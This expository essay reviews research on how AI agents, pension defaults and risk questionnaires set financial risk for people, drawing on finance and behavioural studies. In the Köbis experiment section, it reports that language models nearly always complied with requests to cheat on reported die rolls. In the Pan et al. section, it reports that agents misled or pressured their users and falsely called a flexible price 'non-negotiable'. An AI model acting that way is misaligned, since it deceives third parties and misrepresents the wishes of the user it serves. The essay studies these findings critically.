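When the researchers ran the simulation with only women's prompts, the average share in risky assets was 3.48 percentage points lower than with only men's. Wealth at age 60 was 4.1% lower, although the two groups saved nearly the same amount. The gap could arise because women write different prompts, which the researchers call demand, or because the model answers the same prompt differently when it infers that a woman wrote it, which they call supply.

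To separate the two, they took the 83% of prompts that didn't state the writer's gender. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the beginning of each at random, so that half of the women's prompts, on average, carried a man's label and vice versa. They then estimated

Y = β_D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + group effects

where Y is the recommended share in risky assets, each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the group effects account for age, income and employment. The table shows the estimates in percentage points, relative to a man's prompt with a man's label.

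| Who wrote the prompt | Label "I am a man" | Label "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman | −0.92 | −1.46 |

Only the label changes across a row, and only the writer changes down a column. The writer accounts for 0.92 of the 1.46 points, or about two-thirds, and the label accounts for the rest. The random labels make this a real experiment on the model, because nothing else about the prompt differs. Given the standard errors, though, the label's share could be anywhere from about 22% to 52%.

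The label's effect is also small. If stocks return five percentage points more a year than safe assets, holding 0.54 points less in stocks costs someone with $100,000 about $27 a year on average. But the 1.46-point gap is less than half of the full gap, partly because the experiment left out prompts that state the writer's gender, where the gap is much larger. Women stated their gender more often than men did. An agent that can read a user's email will usually learn the user's gender without a label.

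It is harder to say whether the label should matter. Choukhmane and colleagues say the model may be making a reasonable inference about risk tolerance or repeating a stereotype. On Buchak's view, an adviser who lacks information about a person should not substitute a group average, though she would allow for caution. A user who has stated a risk tolerance has a stronger complaint, because the agent then doesn't need the label.

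The larger part of the gap comes from the prompts themselves, and it is just as hard to interpret. Men's prompts mentioned stocks more often, and women's mentioned debt and bank deposits. That could reflect a difference in how much risk they wanted, or only a difference in vocabulary. People with low financial literacy also received advice with 2.35 points less in risky assets, and some of them may not have known how to ask for more. The survey asked about risk preferences, but the comparisons are by gender, literacy and experience with AI. Comparing cautious and bold respondents would have tested whether a prompt conveys its writer's risk tolerance to the model.

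### Rules, examples and a dial

People write prompts freely, but a goal template restricts them to certain fields. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether the form of an instruction affects what people ask for. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could gain by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave a machine instructions in one of three randomly assigned forms:

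- **Rules.** They specified which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Examples.** They chose one of three sets of training data, in which the reports were honest, sometimes too high, or always six.
- **A goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they delegated using rules, 50% using examples and 15% using the dial. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

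Of these, the dial is the closest to a field in a goal template, but the 15% is easy to misread. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the effect doesn't come only from how they classified honesty. It also held with new labels that mentioned only profit.

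In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, similar to the rate with rules and far below the rate with the dial. The language models that received the instructions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly always obeyed requests for full cheating. About half of the human agents refused, although the researchers paid them to comply.

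The experiment measures honesty. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a dial lets people ask for a lie without spelling it out, but people don't need to be indirect when asking for a safer portfolio. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that a dial makes people request more risk. It does show that changing how people give instructions can change what they ask for, even when the task and pay stay the same. A designer who replaces a text box with a slider can't assume that users will ask for the same things. A slider from "protect my money" to "maximize returns" would also leave the agent to decide how large a loss a middle position allows.

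### Bargaining from a written prompt

A bargaining agent takes a risk whenever it holds out for a better price, because the other side may walk away. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota. If talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at $20,500 gained the seller $2,500 and the buyer $1,500, and if they made no deal, neither gained anything. Each person wrote one prompt for each role, could test both as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on the gains.

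Imas and colleagues report that when agents built on the same model bargained for people, outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than when people bargained with each other directly. This suggests that the model alone did not determine the result. People's measured traits, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents never saw them. A numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. The style of people's prompts also mattered there, and warm agents reached different results from dominant ones.

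Some of the variation in outcomes could come from people's attitudes to risk rather than their skill, and the design can't separate the two. Imas argues in the slides that differences in risk aversion should not affect the outcomes, because the bonus gave everyone the same goal. Expected utility theory supports this, since the bonus was at most $4 and people should be nearly risk-neutral over so small a sum. But suppose a firm prompt gains $3,000 in 60% of negotiations and nothing in the rest, while a softer one always gains $1,700. The firm prompt gains more on average, at $1,800, but a person with the risk function r(p) = p² treats the 60% chance as 36%, so they would value the firm prompt at only $1,080 and write the softer one.

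Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that prompts matter. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for under ten minutes each about what they would buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Agents prompted with the results then made 186 deals for the employees' belongings, worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for kindness to colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for those prices.

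Anthropic's result is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. Employees chose their own style, so the aggressive ones may have differed in other ways. With so few people, the estimates are also very imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, but the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Buyers with the stronger of two Claude models saved $2.45, a difference Anthropic found significant. The experiment could easily have missed an instruction effect of that size. An asking price is also an instruction about risk, because a seller who sets a high one accepts a greater chance of not selling.

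Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), is better designed for this purpose. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books, and Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between models. Instructions seem to matter more when people put more work into them. Participants in the Imas study wrote whole strategies and could test them for a bonus, which probably made their prompts more varied and more effective than notes from a short chat.

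### When the user stays involved

A user can also guide an agent while it works. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents working alone with agents consulting a user, in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. The agents working alone had a written description of their user's preferences. The others had to learn the same preferences by talking to a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who also had to approve the final deal.

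| User's involvement | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Talks throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Talks only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Answers only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |

With an active user, agents conceded in smaller steps and made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. They also more often presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit, in 17.35% of runs compared with 2.92%. One user called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Such a claim risks losing the user's deal, because both sides get nothing if time runs out. Such claims also had almost no connection with higher payouts.

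Average payouts also don't show how often agents fail to reach a deal. Two agents could have the same average even if one fails in 2% of games and the other in 20%. Real people may also behave differently from a simulated user that always knows its own preferences. The study still shows that communicating the same wishes in two different ways can lead an agent to bargain differently, so a test with written instructions may not predict how an agent acts once its user joins in.

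*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in an experiment where 243 people, in groups of three, played three games trading coloured chips. An adviser proposed trades, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate traded for the player. All three used the same language model, and players could ignore the help on any turn. More people preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. People often changed or ignored the model's suggestions when using the adviser or the coach, which the researchers link to "risk-averse social norms".

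The design doesn't establish that risk aversion was the reason. Players know what each chip is worth to them, so an accepted trade has no uncertain value. The gamble is whether anyone accepts. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, describe the game in detail. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player's value for another colour is equally likely to be anything from $0.10 to $1.00. Suppose you value blue chips at $0.20 and the other two players accept any trade that benefits them:

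- Offering 10 blue for 6 green gains you $1 with a probability of about 95%.
- Offering 10 blue for 10 green gains you $3 with a probability of about 80%.

A player who switches from the second offer to the first may be avoiding rejection, trying to be fair, or misjudging the odds. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to ask players how likely they thought each offer was to be accepted. Qian and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and human players made similar total gains with very different offers. GPT-4o made more conservative offers, which other copies of it usually accepted. It is therefore hard to tell from gains alone how much risk an agent took.

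### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared the risk an agent took with the risk its user wanted, and none varied a default level of risk. Choukhmane and colleagues came closest to making that comparison, since they had both the prompts and answers about risk preferences. Köbis and colleagues came closest to varying a default, but they changed the type of form, not a preselected answer on it. Audits that change a client's stated risk answer test whether an AI adviser responds to it, but not what happens when the client accepts an answer the product has filled in.

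The missing experiment would give the same users the same task and change only the template's default risk level. For the $400 fare, it could work like this:

1. The researchers measure each participant's own certainty equivalent for the wait.
2. Everyone fills in the same template, with an objective, a budget, a deadline and the highest price worth paying today to avoid the wait. For a random half, the last field already contains $390, and for the others it contains $430. Anyone can change it.
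3. The same version of the same model then handles many fares for each participant, and the researchers record the highest price at which it buys.
4. Some weeks later, participants repeat the task with the other default. This removes differences between people, though some will remember their earlier answer.

The two sets of agents will differ by $40 if everyone keeps the default and the agents follow it, and by close to zero if everyone enters their own figure. A difference of $28 would mean that 70% of the change in the default carried over to the agents' behaviour. Comparing that behaviour with the participants' certainty equivalents would then show which default brought agents closer to what people wanted.

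A third group, whose template has no risk field, would show what the model does by itself. A field with a badly chosen default could be worse than no field if most people leave the default unchanged. The experiment doesn't need to be large. Even without the repeat, about 390 people in each group would give researchers the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of agents that buy at $400.

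## What pension records show about risk levels chosen for savers

Workplace pensions are the best-documented case of a default risk level set by someone else. Many American employees save part of their pay in a 401(k) plan, a tax-favoured account with a menu of investment funds. Traditionally, employees had to sign up, decide how much to save and pick the funds. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up every new employee who doesn't object, and sets a default savings rate and fund for those who don't choose their own. The fund determines how much risk they take. Employees can change both settings at any time, and the plan's records show who does.

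### One company before and after automatic enrolment

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment on 1 April 1998. By default, the company put 3% of each new employee's pay into a money market fund, which holds short-term loans and behaves much like cash. The choice of funds and the company's own contributions stayed the same. People hired earlier still had to sign up themselves, so the researchers could compare employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after.

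| | Hired in the year before | Hired in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan after 3 to 15 months | 37% | 86% |
| Saving 3% of pay, all in the money market fund | 1% | 61% |
| Share of participants' contributions going to stocks | about 70% | 16% |
| Share going to the money market fund | under 10% | 80% |

The two groups were similar in age at hiring, region and type of work, so different attitudes to risk probably don't explain a gap this large. If stock returns vary by about 20% a year, the stocks alone would make the earlier group's new savings vary by about 14% a year and the later group's by 3%.

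The company also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day. To check whether earlier eligibility affected participation, Madrian and Shea compared two groups who had to sign up themselves. After 15 to 27 months in the job, 48.7% of those who had waited a year were in the plan, against 49.4% of those who had become eligible sooner.

Part of the shift toward cash came from people who would otherwise not have saved in the plan at all. To account for them, Madrian and Shea first looked at the savings rate. Automatic enrolment brought in an extra 48.5% of employees. If all of them had stayed at the default rate of 3% and everyone else had behaved as before, 52.9% of the new employees would have been saving 3%. The actual figure was 65.1%. So at least 12% of employees, or about a third of those who would have joined anyway, saved at the default rate but would otherwise have picked another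 one. The same calculation for the money market fund gives about 14%.

The lowest-paid employees, who could least afford losses, were also the most likely to leave the level of risk to their employer. Among those earning less than $20,000 a year, 74% kept both the default rate and the default fund, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000.

### How long the default lasted

*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) followed the same company for 27 months after the change and added two others, an office equipment company that enrolled people at 2% of pay and a food company that enrolled them at 3%. Both used a stable value fund, another cautious investment that aims to protect savings and pay steady interest. At the food company, the study covered only people hired at age 40 or older.

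At first, 65% to 87% of the new participants kept both the default savings rate and the default fund. That fell to 40% to 54% after two years, and to about 45% after three years at the two companies with records that long. At the office equipment company, 38% still had both defaults after four years. People were slower to leave the default fund than the default savings rate.

The records end in 2000 and cover no employee under automatic enrolment for more than four years, so they can't show whether the people still in the default ever left it. Employees in the original study enrolled by filling in a form or calling the plan's administrator, and a setting in an app might be easier to change.

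Choi and colleagues also report figures for all employees, including those outside the plan. These help to show what the default replaced:

| Company and time since hiring | Only the default fund: hired before / after the change | Some other mix of funds: hired before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Health company, 3–5 months | 0.7% / 76.7% | 30.4% / 9.7% |
| Health company, 24–26 months | 2.3% / 43.6% | 50.4% / 44.3% |
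| Office equipment company, 24–29 months | 8.9% / 52.7% | 42.0% / 36.3% |
| Office equipment company, 42–47 months | 6.7% / 47.2% | 57.2% / 43.2% |

If the two groups would otherwise have made the same choices, the gap in the last column is the share of employees who would have picked their own mix but didn't. At the health company, the gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 6 in two years, so most people with a view of their own had acted on it by then. At the office equipment company, the gap was 14 points after nearly four years and showed no sign of shrinking. In both companies, most of those who held only the default fund after these periods would probably have had no pension savings there without automatic enrolment.

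### Why people stay with a default

Some people may keep a default because it happens to suit them. This is unlikely for most of those who would have joined the plan anyway, since only 1% of the employees hired earlier had chosen 3% and the money market fund. It is harder to rule out for those who would not have joined on their own. People who never joined never had to choose between cash and stocks, so the records don't show how much investment risk they wanted.

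Inertia is the explanation with the most direct support. If people dislike the default but put off changing it, they should switch gradually as they find time to compare funds. Madrian and Shea observed this at the health company, where the share of participants with both defaults fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months of employment. Nearly everyone who left the plan altogether did so in the first month, but that is a yes-or-no decision, which is simpler than choosing among nine funds and fifteen savings rates.

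Other employees seem to have read the default as advice. People hired before April 1998 had no default fund and had to pick one when they joined the plan. They rarely chose the money market fund if they joined before the company made it the default for new staff. Those who joined afterwards chose it much more often, and more of them put all their contributions in it. Inertia can't explain this, because they had to make a choice. Madrian and Shea conclude that some of them took the company's default as a recommendation. But people who wait a year or more to join may also be more cautious or know less about investing, so the effect of the implied advice could be smaller than it looks.

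A default can also influence people who change it. Choi and colleagues looked at employees who had changed the default savings rate, the default fund, or both. At the health company, these employees still held 32% of their savings in the default fund, compared with 7% for employees hired before automatic enrolment. Some had raised their savings rate but kept the default fund. Others may have started from the default and moved only part of the way to what they wanted, which psychologists call anchoring. The difference was much smaller at the office equipment company, 22% against 19%, so anchoring may depend on the plan or the workforce.

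These explanations suggest different remedies. Madrian and Shea recommend a short menu of popular options if the complexity of the choice causes the delay, and investment education if people lack information or treat the default as advice. A reminder to review the fund would do little for someone who believes the employer has picked the best one.

### How US law moved the default

Most employers with automatic enrolment chose cautious default funds. Choi and colleagues cite a 2001 industry survey in which 66% of these employers used a stable value or money market fund as the default. Employers had a legal reason for caution, because employees might sue if a default fund that held stocks lost money. A lawsuit over gains missed by holding cash would presumably have been harder to win.

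But cautious defaults can leave people with less saved. Madrian and Shea simulated 20 years of saving at the health company, using historical returns and assuming that nobody ever changed their settings. From the fourth year, average savings were typically higher under the old system, even though fewer people took part, because those who did saved more and held more stocks. By year 20, the median employee had less than half as much under automatic enrolment. Employees with little saved did better under automatic enrolment, which stayed ahead at the 25th percentile until year 19. The simulation is a worst case because it assumes that nobody changes their settings. Choi and colleagues found that automatic enrolment made little difference to average savings in the actual records, which cover only the first few years.

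The Pension Protection Act of 2006 changed employers' incentives. As Balduzzi and Reuter (2017), in *Heterogeneity in Target Date Funds*, explain, it relieves employers of liability for market losses if they put employees who make no choice into an approved kind of investment. The US Department of Labor set out the approved kinds in a 2007 rule. The main ones are:

- target date funds
- balanced funds, which hold a mix of stocks and bonds
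- managed accounts, in which a professional chooses the investments

The aim was to move people out of money market funds, then the main default, and into long-term investments suited to their age. A target date fund shifts from stocks to bonds according to a formula called a glide path, partly because younger workers have decades of pay ahead of them, which makes a loss easier to bear. The formula therefore accounts for one part of risk capacity, but nobody has to ask the saver about risk tolerance.

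Between 2006 and 2014, the share of 401(k) participants with money in target date funds rose from 19% to 48%. Some participants chose the funds themselves, and the funds were already growing before the law. The US government had decided that too much caution was a danger to people who expressed no preference, so the new default took more risk for them. Buchak would instead choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude.

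### Same retirement year, different risk

A target date fund's name gives a retirement year, but funds with the same year can carry very different risks. Balduzzi and Reuter used daily returns to separate each fund's exposure to markets from the risk that was its own:

R = β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + β₃F₃ + β₄F₄ + β₅F₅ + α

R is the fund's return above a safe rate. F₁ to F₅ are the returns on US stocks, foreign stocks, US bonds, foreign bonds and commodities, and each β measures how strongly the fund moves with that market. The remainder, α, comes from the fund's own choices, such as which shares it picked. The researchers measured the fund's own risk by how much α varied over time.

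In 2009, the 67 funds for people retiring in 2015 or 2020 returned 25.1% on average, but the best returned 23.5 percentage points more than the worst. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the gap was 27.2 points. For someone with $100,000 saved and about a decade from retirement, that was a difference of $27,200 in one year. The funds' exposure to US stocks (β) also differed by as much as 0.64 in 2009, so a 10% fall in US stocks would by itself have reduced the most exposed fund's return by 6.4 points more than the least exposed fund's.

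The spread in risk grew after 2006, even excluding the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. Balduzzi and Reuter tested whether this was because providers were taking more risk to win customers or because employers were demanding funds that suited different kinds of workers.

A small provider has more to gain from a gamble. Suppose a fund company earns 0.5% a year on the money it manages, and a risky strategy has a 10% chance of attracting $1 billion, which would bring in $5 million a year in fees. If the strategy fails, a company that manages $50 million loses all its clients and $250,000 a year in fees. The gamble is worth 0.1 × $5 million − 0.9 × $0.25 million = $275,000 a year on average. A company that manages $100 billion would lose $5 million a year in fees if failure drove away 1% of its money, so the same gamble would cost it $4 million a year on average.

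The records fit this account. New money went mainly to funds with a high α. The top quarter of funds by α attracted 17.1 percentage points more new money, relative to their size, than the bottom quarter. Providers that entered the market after 2006 and had at most 1% of it ran the funds that deviated most from the average for their retirement year. Balduzzi and Reuter estimate that these funds' returns typically deviated by 6.9 percentage points a year more than those of funds from providers with over 5% of the market. That figure is probably too high, because they multiplied a monthly deviation by 12, which assumes that a fund that beats the average one month keeps beating it all year. If the deviations are independent from month to month, the correct multiplier is √12, which gives about 2 points.

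Savers got no reward for the extra risk. The small newcomers' risk-adjusted return (α) was 0.067 percentage points a month lower than the large providers', or about 0.8 points a year. But few savers were in these funds. In 2012, the companies that entered after 2006 together managed only 4.4% of the money in target date funds, while the three largest providers managed 75%.

To test whether employers matched funds to their workers, the researchers used 2010 data on 7,983 retirement plans. There were two plausible kinds of matching:

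- An employer in an unstable industry could choose a safer fund, because its workers' pay is already at risk.
- Risky companies might attract bolder workers, and then choose a riskier fund to suit them.

A plan's exposure to US stocks depended far more on which company supplied its fund than on the industry its employees worked in. When an industry's risk was one standard deviation higher, its plans' exposure rose by less than 0.003. Exposure was 0.077 to 0.102 higher when the fund came from a small provider that had entered the market after 2006.

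The two kinds of matching could cancel out in the average, so Balduzzi and Reuter also checked whether unusually risky or safe companies chose unusually risky or safe funds. Again they found little evidence of this. But the tests used the risk of a company's shares or industry as a stand-in for its workers' circumstances and attitudes, so they could have missed an employer that had surveyed its workers and chosen a fund accordingly.

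A more likely explanation is convenience. Among plans whose accounts were kept by an investment company, that company managed 76% of the target date funds but only 39% of the other investments. About 96% of the plans that offered target date mutual funds got them from a single provider. Cautious employees who realized that a fund with an earlier retirement year would lower their risk could pick one, but they usually couldn't compare two providers' funds for the same year.

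Balduzzi and Reuter also simulated what this could cost a saver. They compared a person assigned to a known fund with one assigned at random, with larger providers more likely to come up. Using Fidelity's funds as the benchmark and data from after 2006, random assignment was as bad as losing 2.17% a year for certain. Over 45 years that is equivalent to

1 − e^(−0.0217 × 45) ≈ 62%

of the saver's initial wealth. With data from before the law, the cost was about 8%. The 62% is an extreme case, since it assumes that the person keeps the same provider for 45 years and that everyone wants the same level of risk. Seven of the ten companies that left the market between 2009 and 2012 had entered it after 2006, so many savers in the riskiest funds would not have stayed in them that long.

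### Dutch pension funds have to ask

Under Dutch pension rules that took effect on 1 July 2023, a fund must survey its members at least every five years on how much risk they want. *Haal waardevolle inzichten uit het RPO* (2024), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, explains that the survey must cover both risk tolerance and risk capacity. For example, the merchant navy's fund, Koopvaardij, asked about the two separately in its survey (*Results of risk appetite survey*, 2024).

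PensioenMagazine (2024) describes four stages:

1. The fund surveys a representative sample of its members.
2. It sets a risk attitude for each age group. This includes the most risk the group should bear and the lowest expected return it should accept.
3. It translates these limits into an investment policy, into rules for dividing gains and losses among age groups, or both.
4. It checks the policy against the limits.

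The Dutch central bank's workshop slides, *een dialoog over RISICOHOUDING* (DNB, 2023), make the fund's board responsible for weighing the survey answers against academic research and the members' characteristics, so the answers alone don't determine the limits.

Funds that have surveyed members since the rules took effect also calculate members' relative risk aversion, the γ that Choukhmane and colleagues used to summarize GPT-5.2's investment advice. AFM gives an example of a question that could distort the result. Members choose between their expected pension for certain and a gamble with equal chances of doubling or halving it. A person with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) values the two options equally, because ½ ln 2 + ½ ln ½ = 0. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble, which pays 25% more on average. The question can separate people with a γ above 1 from those below it. But because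 it describes the outcomes as gains and losses around a secure pension, fear of loss may make people look more cautious than they are. AFM recommends stating each outcome as an amount of money.

AFM reviewed ten funds' surveys in 2024 and found worse problems. Some questions offered a higher expected pension with hardly any extra risk, so they did not measure risk tolerance. In a few surveys, one option was worse than the other in every outcome shown, yet some members consistently chose it. They may have misread the charts or the probabilities. Nearly all the surveys covered a wide enough range to identify very cautious and very bold members, which was an improvement on the previous year's review, when many answers were at the top or bottom of the available range.

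Few pension fund members respond to surveys about risk. Pensioenfonds PGB's *Our participants have told us how much risk they are willing* (2024) reports that the fund invited more than 408,000 people and about 6% responded. Those roughly 24,000 responses are enough for precise averages, but the averages could still be biased if cautious or poorer members were less likely to respond. Kortleve (2025), in *How much risk are participants willing and able to take*, describes surveys that the pension manager PGGM ran for several funds. About 10% of the people invited completed them, and people with low incomes or debts were less likely to finish. PGGM adjusted its analysis for this, but the adjustment can't show how people who didn't complete the survey would have answered.

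In PGGM's surveys, members chose a level of risk from 0 to 10 and immediately saw how it would change their expected pension and the range of possible outcomes. Younger people, men and people with higher incomes tended to choose more risk. The surveys ended with a control question about risk, and PGGM excluded the about 20% of respondents who had chosen a high level but then said they wanted no risk. Some of them had surely misunderstood the tool. Others may really have wanted no risk, and excluding them would make members seem more willing to take risk than they are.

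Many members also accepted a wide range of levels. Someone who preferred a 5 might be comfortable with anything from 2 to 8, according to Kortleve. This makes a single level for a whole age group easier to defend, because a 6 would be acceptable both to that person and to someone who wanted a 7. The wide range could also mean that people had no firm view and would have accepted whatever the tool showed them. The range was narrower among people with higher incomes and more education, who Kortleve thinks have a clearer idea of what they want.

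Pensioenfonds PGB's *Results risk preference survey* explains that the fund analyses answers by group, for example by age, and doesn't use them to invest for each member individually. A cautious 30-year-old therefore affects the risk level for all members of about that age but still gets the group's level, not the one they asked for. The Dutch rule gives members a collective say in the default, which American savers lack.

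### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A business that offers its customers an AI agent is in much the same position as an employer that picks a pension fund. It chooses a supplier, often for convenience, and the supplier's product comes with a level of risk. Customers could take a preselected "balanced" setting as advice, as some employees did with the money market fund. Small agent providers could also have the same incentives as small fund providers. For example, if a comparison site ranked AI travel agents by the average fare they had recently paid, a new company with few users would have little to lose by gambling on prices.

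A pension fund applies one choice for years, while an agent might make several risky decisions in a day, which gives the user more chances to notice a setting that doesn't fit. But each decision matters less. In the $400 fare example, an agent that waits costs the logarithmic traveller the equivalent of $8, and few people would search a settings page to save that much. Constant approval requests gave users of OpenAI's coding agent a reason to loosen its permissions. A risk level doesn't cause such interruptions, so users may be more likely to leave it unchanged.

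An agent's user also gets faster feedback than a saver does, though much of it is misleading. A saver in a cash fund sees a steady balance every year and may not discover for decades how much growth they missed. If an agent always waits for cheaper fares, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent bookings will cost $600. The user soon learns that the agent sometimes pays too much, but takes far longer to learn whether waiting is worthwhile. The average saving is $10 and the standard deviation of the price is about $137, so the user would need around 750 bookings before the average saving was twice its standard error. A user who judged the agent by its first few bad results might choose more caution than they would with full information.

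A poor default is also easier to correct before it does much harm in a pension than in an agent. An employee who earns $30,000 and saves 3% of pay has put in about $1,125 after 15 months. If stocks return five percentage points more a year than cash, holding cash for that long has cost about $35 on average. The loss is small because the employee has saved little so far, and the whole balance can still be moved to stocks. An agent can make its most harmful decision on the first day, for example by buying a nonrefundable ticket or deleting a file that has no backup, and changing its risk setting afterward affects only later decisions.

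## What risk questionnaires are for and how well they measure

A company can avoid choosing a risk level for its customers by asking them what they want. Investment firms in Europe and the United States have to ask, and usually use a questionnaire. Researchers have studied these questionnaires for decades, and their findings are a useful guide to what an AI agent could learn by asking its user about risk.

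### What an adviser must learn about a client

The EU's suitability rules are part of MiFID II, its main law on investment services. They require firms to find out a client's risk tolerance, ability to bear losses, and knowledge of investing. According to ESMA, a firm that lacks this information cannot advise the client or manage their money.

The firm is responsible for judging suitability. ESMA tells firms not to suggest that clients decide for themselves which investments are suitable, and a disclaimer or signed agreement doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility. In an agent product, by contrast, a user who clicks "approve" on an approval prompt takes on much of the responsibility.

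ESMA also advises firms on how to ask. They should not rely on clients to assess themselves:

| Question to avoid | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Are you comfortable with taking risk? | How large a loss would you accept over a given period? |
| Do you have enough money to invest? | What are your regular income and your debts? |
| Do you understand risk and return? | How would you respond to these good and bad scenarios? |

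The questionnaire's layout should not steer the answers, and clients generally should not be able to skip questions. A firm may prefill answers about a client's experience, but only from reliable records of past transactions, and the client must be able to correct them. The advice on prefilled answers doesn't mention risk tolerance, but if it did apply, a preselected "balanced" setting would be hard to defend, since no transaction record shows that a new customer wants it.

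Firms should contact the client about contradictions, such as a cautious risk profile combined with ambitious goals. ESMA also suggests checking whether a client's profile changed in the days before a purchase, because a salesperson may have encouraged the client to change an answer to make a product appear suitable.

Robo-advisers have to meet the same standard, and ESMA also expects them to tell clients how far humans are involved, whether the questionnaire is the only basis for the advice, and that the client's answers directly affect the advice. An online form can also flag inconsistent answers so that clients can reconsider them. ESMA's stakeholder advisory group, the SMSG, argued that some of the guidance for robo-advisers is relevant to every service that uses questionnaires.

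In the United States, *2111. Suitability*, a rule from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. It lists what brokers should try to learn, including the customer's age, other investments, tax status, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Since June 2020, the rule has not applied to recommendations covered by *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), issued by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. That regulation requires brokers to act in the best interest of retail customers when they recommend a security or an investment strategy, and it sets out duties of disclosure, care, managing conflicts of interest and compliance.

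A completed questionnaire also protects the adviser. An adviser who can show a client's answers has some defence after a loss, even if the answers poorly measured what the client wanted. Dynamic Planner's *15 Question Attitude to Risk Questionnaire Due Diligence* (2024) mentions the danger of claims that an investment contradicts the client's revealed preferences. The company sells its questionnaire to advisers, and more than 310,000 clients a year fill it in.

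### Whether the rules reach chatbots and agents

The EU rules apply to a type of service, regardless of the technology. ESMA's guidelines cover investment firms, banks and certain fund managers when they give investment advice or manage portfolios. A firm that uses a chatbot for either service must still assess suitability. The guidelines don't address general chatbot providers that offer neither service. Someone who asks how much to put in stocks could therefore get a required set of questions from a covered firm's chatbot and an immediate answer from a general one.

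American law is also unclear, because the rules for brokers depend on whether someone has made a recommendation. FINRA does not define "recommendation" and says that whether one has been made depends on the facts and circumstances. An agent that picks shares and buys them may never recommend anything to its user.

This question became more urgent when brokers began to let customers connect other companies' AI agents to their trading accounts. In a letter to the SEC on 23 June, members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026) and several colleagues describe the service's disclaimers, in which brokers state that they don't guarantee that an agent's output is suitable and don't supervise or audit the agents. The lawmakers point out that a model may not have information about the investor's risk tolerance, time horizon or need for cash.

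Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to answer 13 questions by 31 July. One is when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. Another is whether a broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest, change when a customer uses an outside agent. If the broker has made no recommendation and the developer doesn't have to register, it's possible that nobody has a duty to ask the customer about risk.

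SEC officials have shown more interest in agents that regulated firms provide. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, said on 3 February 2026 that worries about liability were slowing the adoption of AI but should not be insurmountable, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He imagined investors talking to an agent from their fund or adviser instead of reading a 200-page document, according to MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI and the Future of Investment Management* (2026). He also invited firms to propose pilot programmes. A regulated firm would provide such an agent, which may not be true of the agents in the congressional letter.

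### Thirteen questions and a score

Grable and Lytton (1999), in *Financial risk tolerance revisited*, developed one of the best-known questionnaires because advisers had no common standard and often wrote their own questions. They began with more than 100 questions from academic and trade publications and removed those that seemed to measure something other than risk tolerance. They tested the remaining 50 on students and dropped questions whose answers didn't fit the general pattern or that nearly duplicated another question. Further analysis reduced the list to 20, then 13.

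Anyone can take the result online as Rutgers' *Investment Risk Tolerance Quiz*. It is also the test that Wang and colleagues gave to six open models. These are some of its questions:

| Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| How would your best friend describe you? | As someone who avoids risk (1) | As a gambler (4) |
| You lose your job three weeks before the holiday of a lifetime. What do you do? | Cancel it (1) | Extend it (4) |
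| Which word comes to mind when you think of risk? | Loss (1) | Thrill (4) |
| What would you do with an unexpected $20,000? | Put it in the bank or another safe account (1) | Buy stocks (3) |
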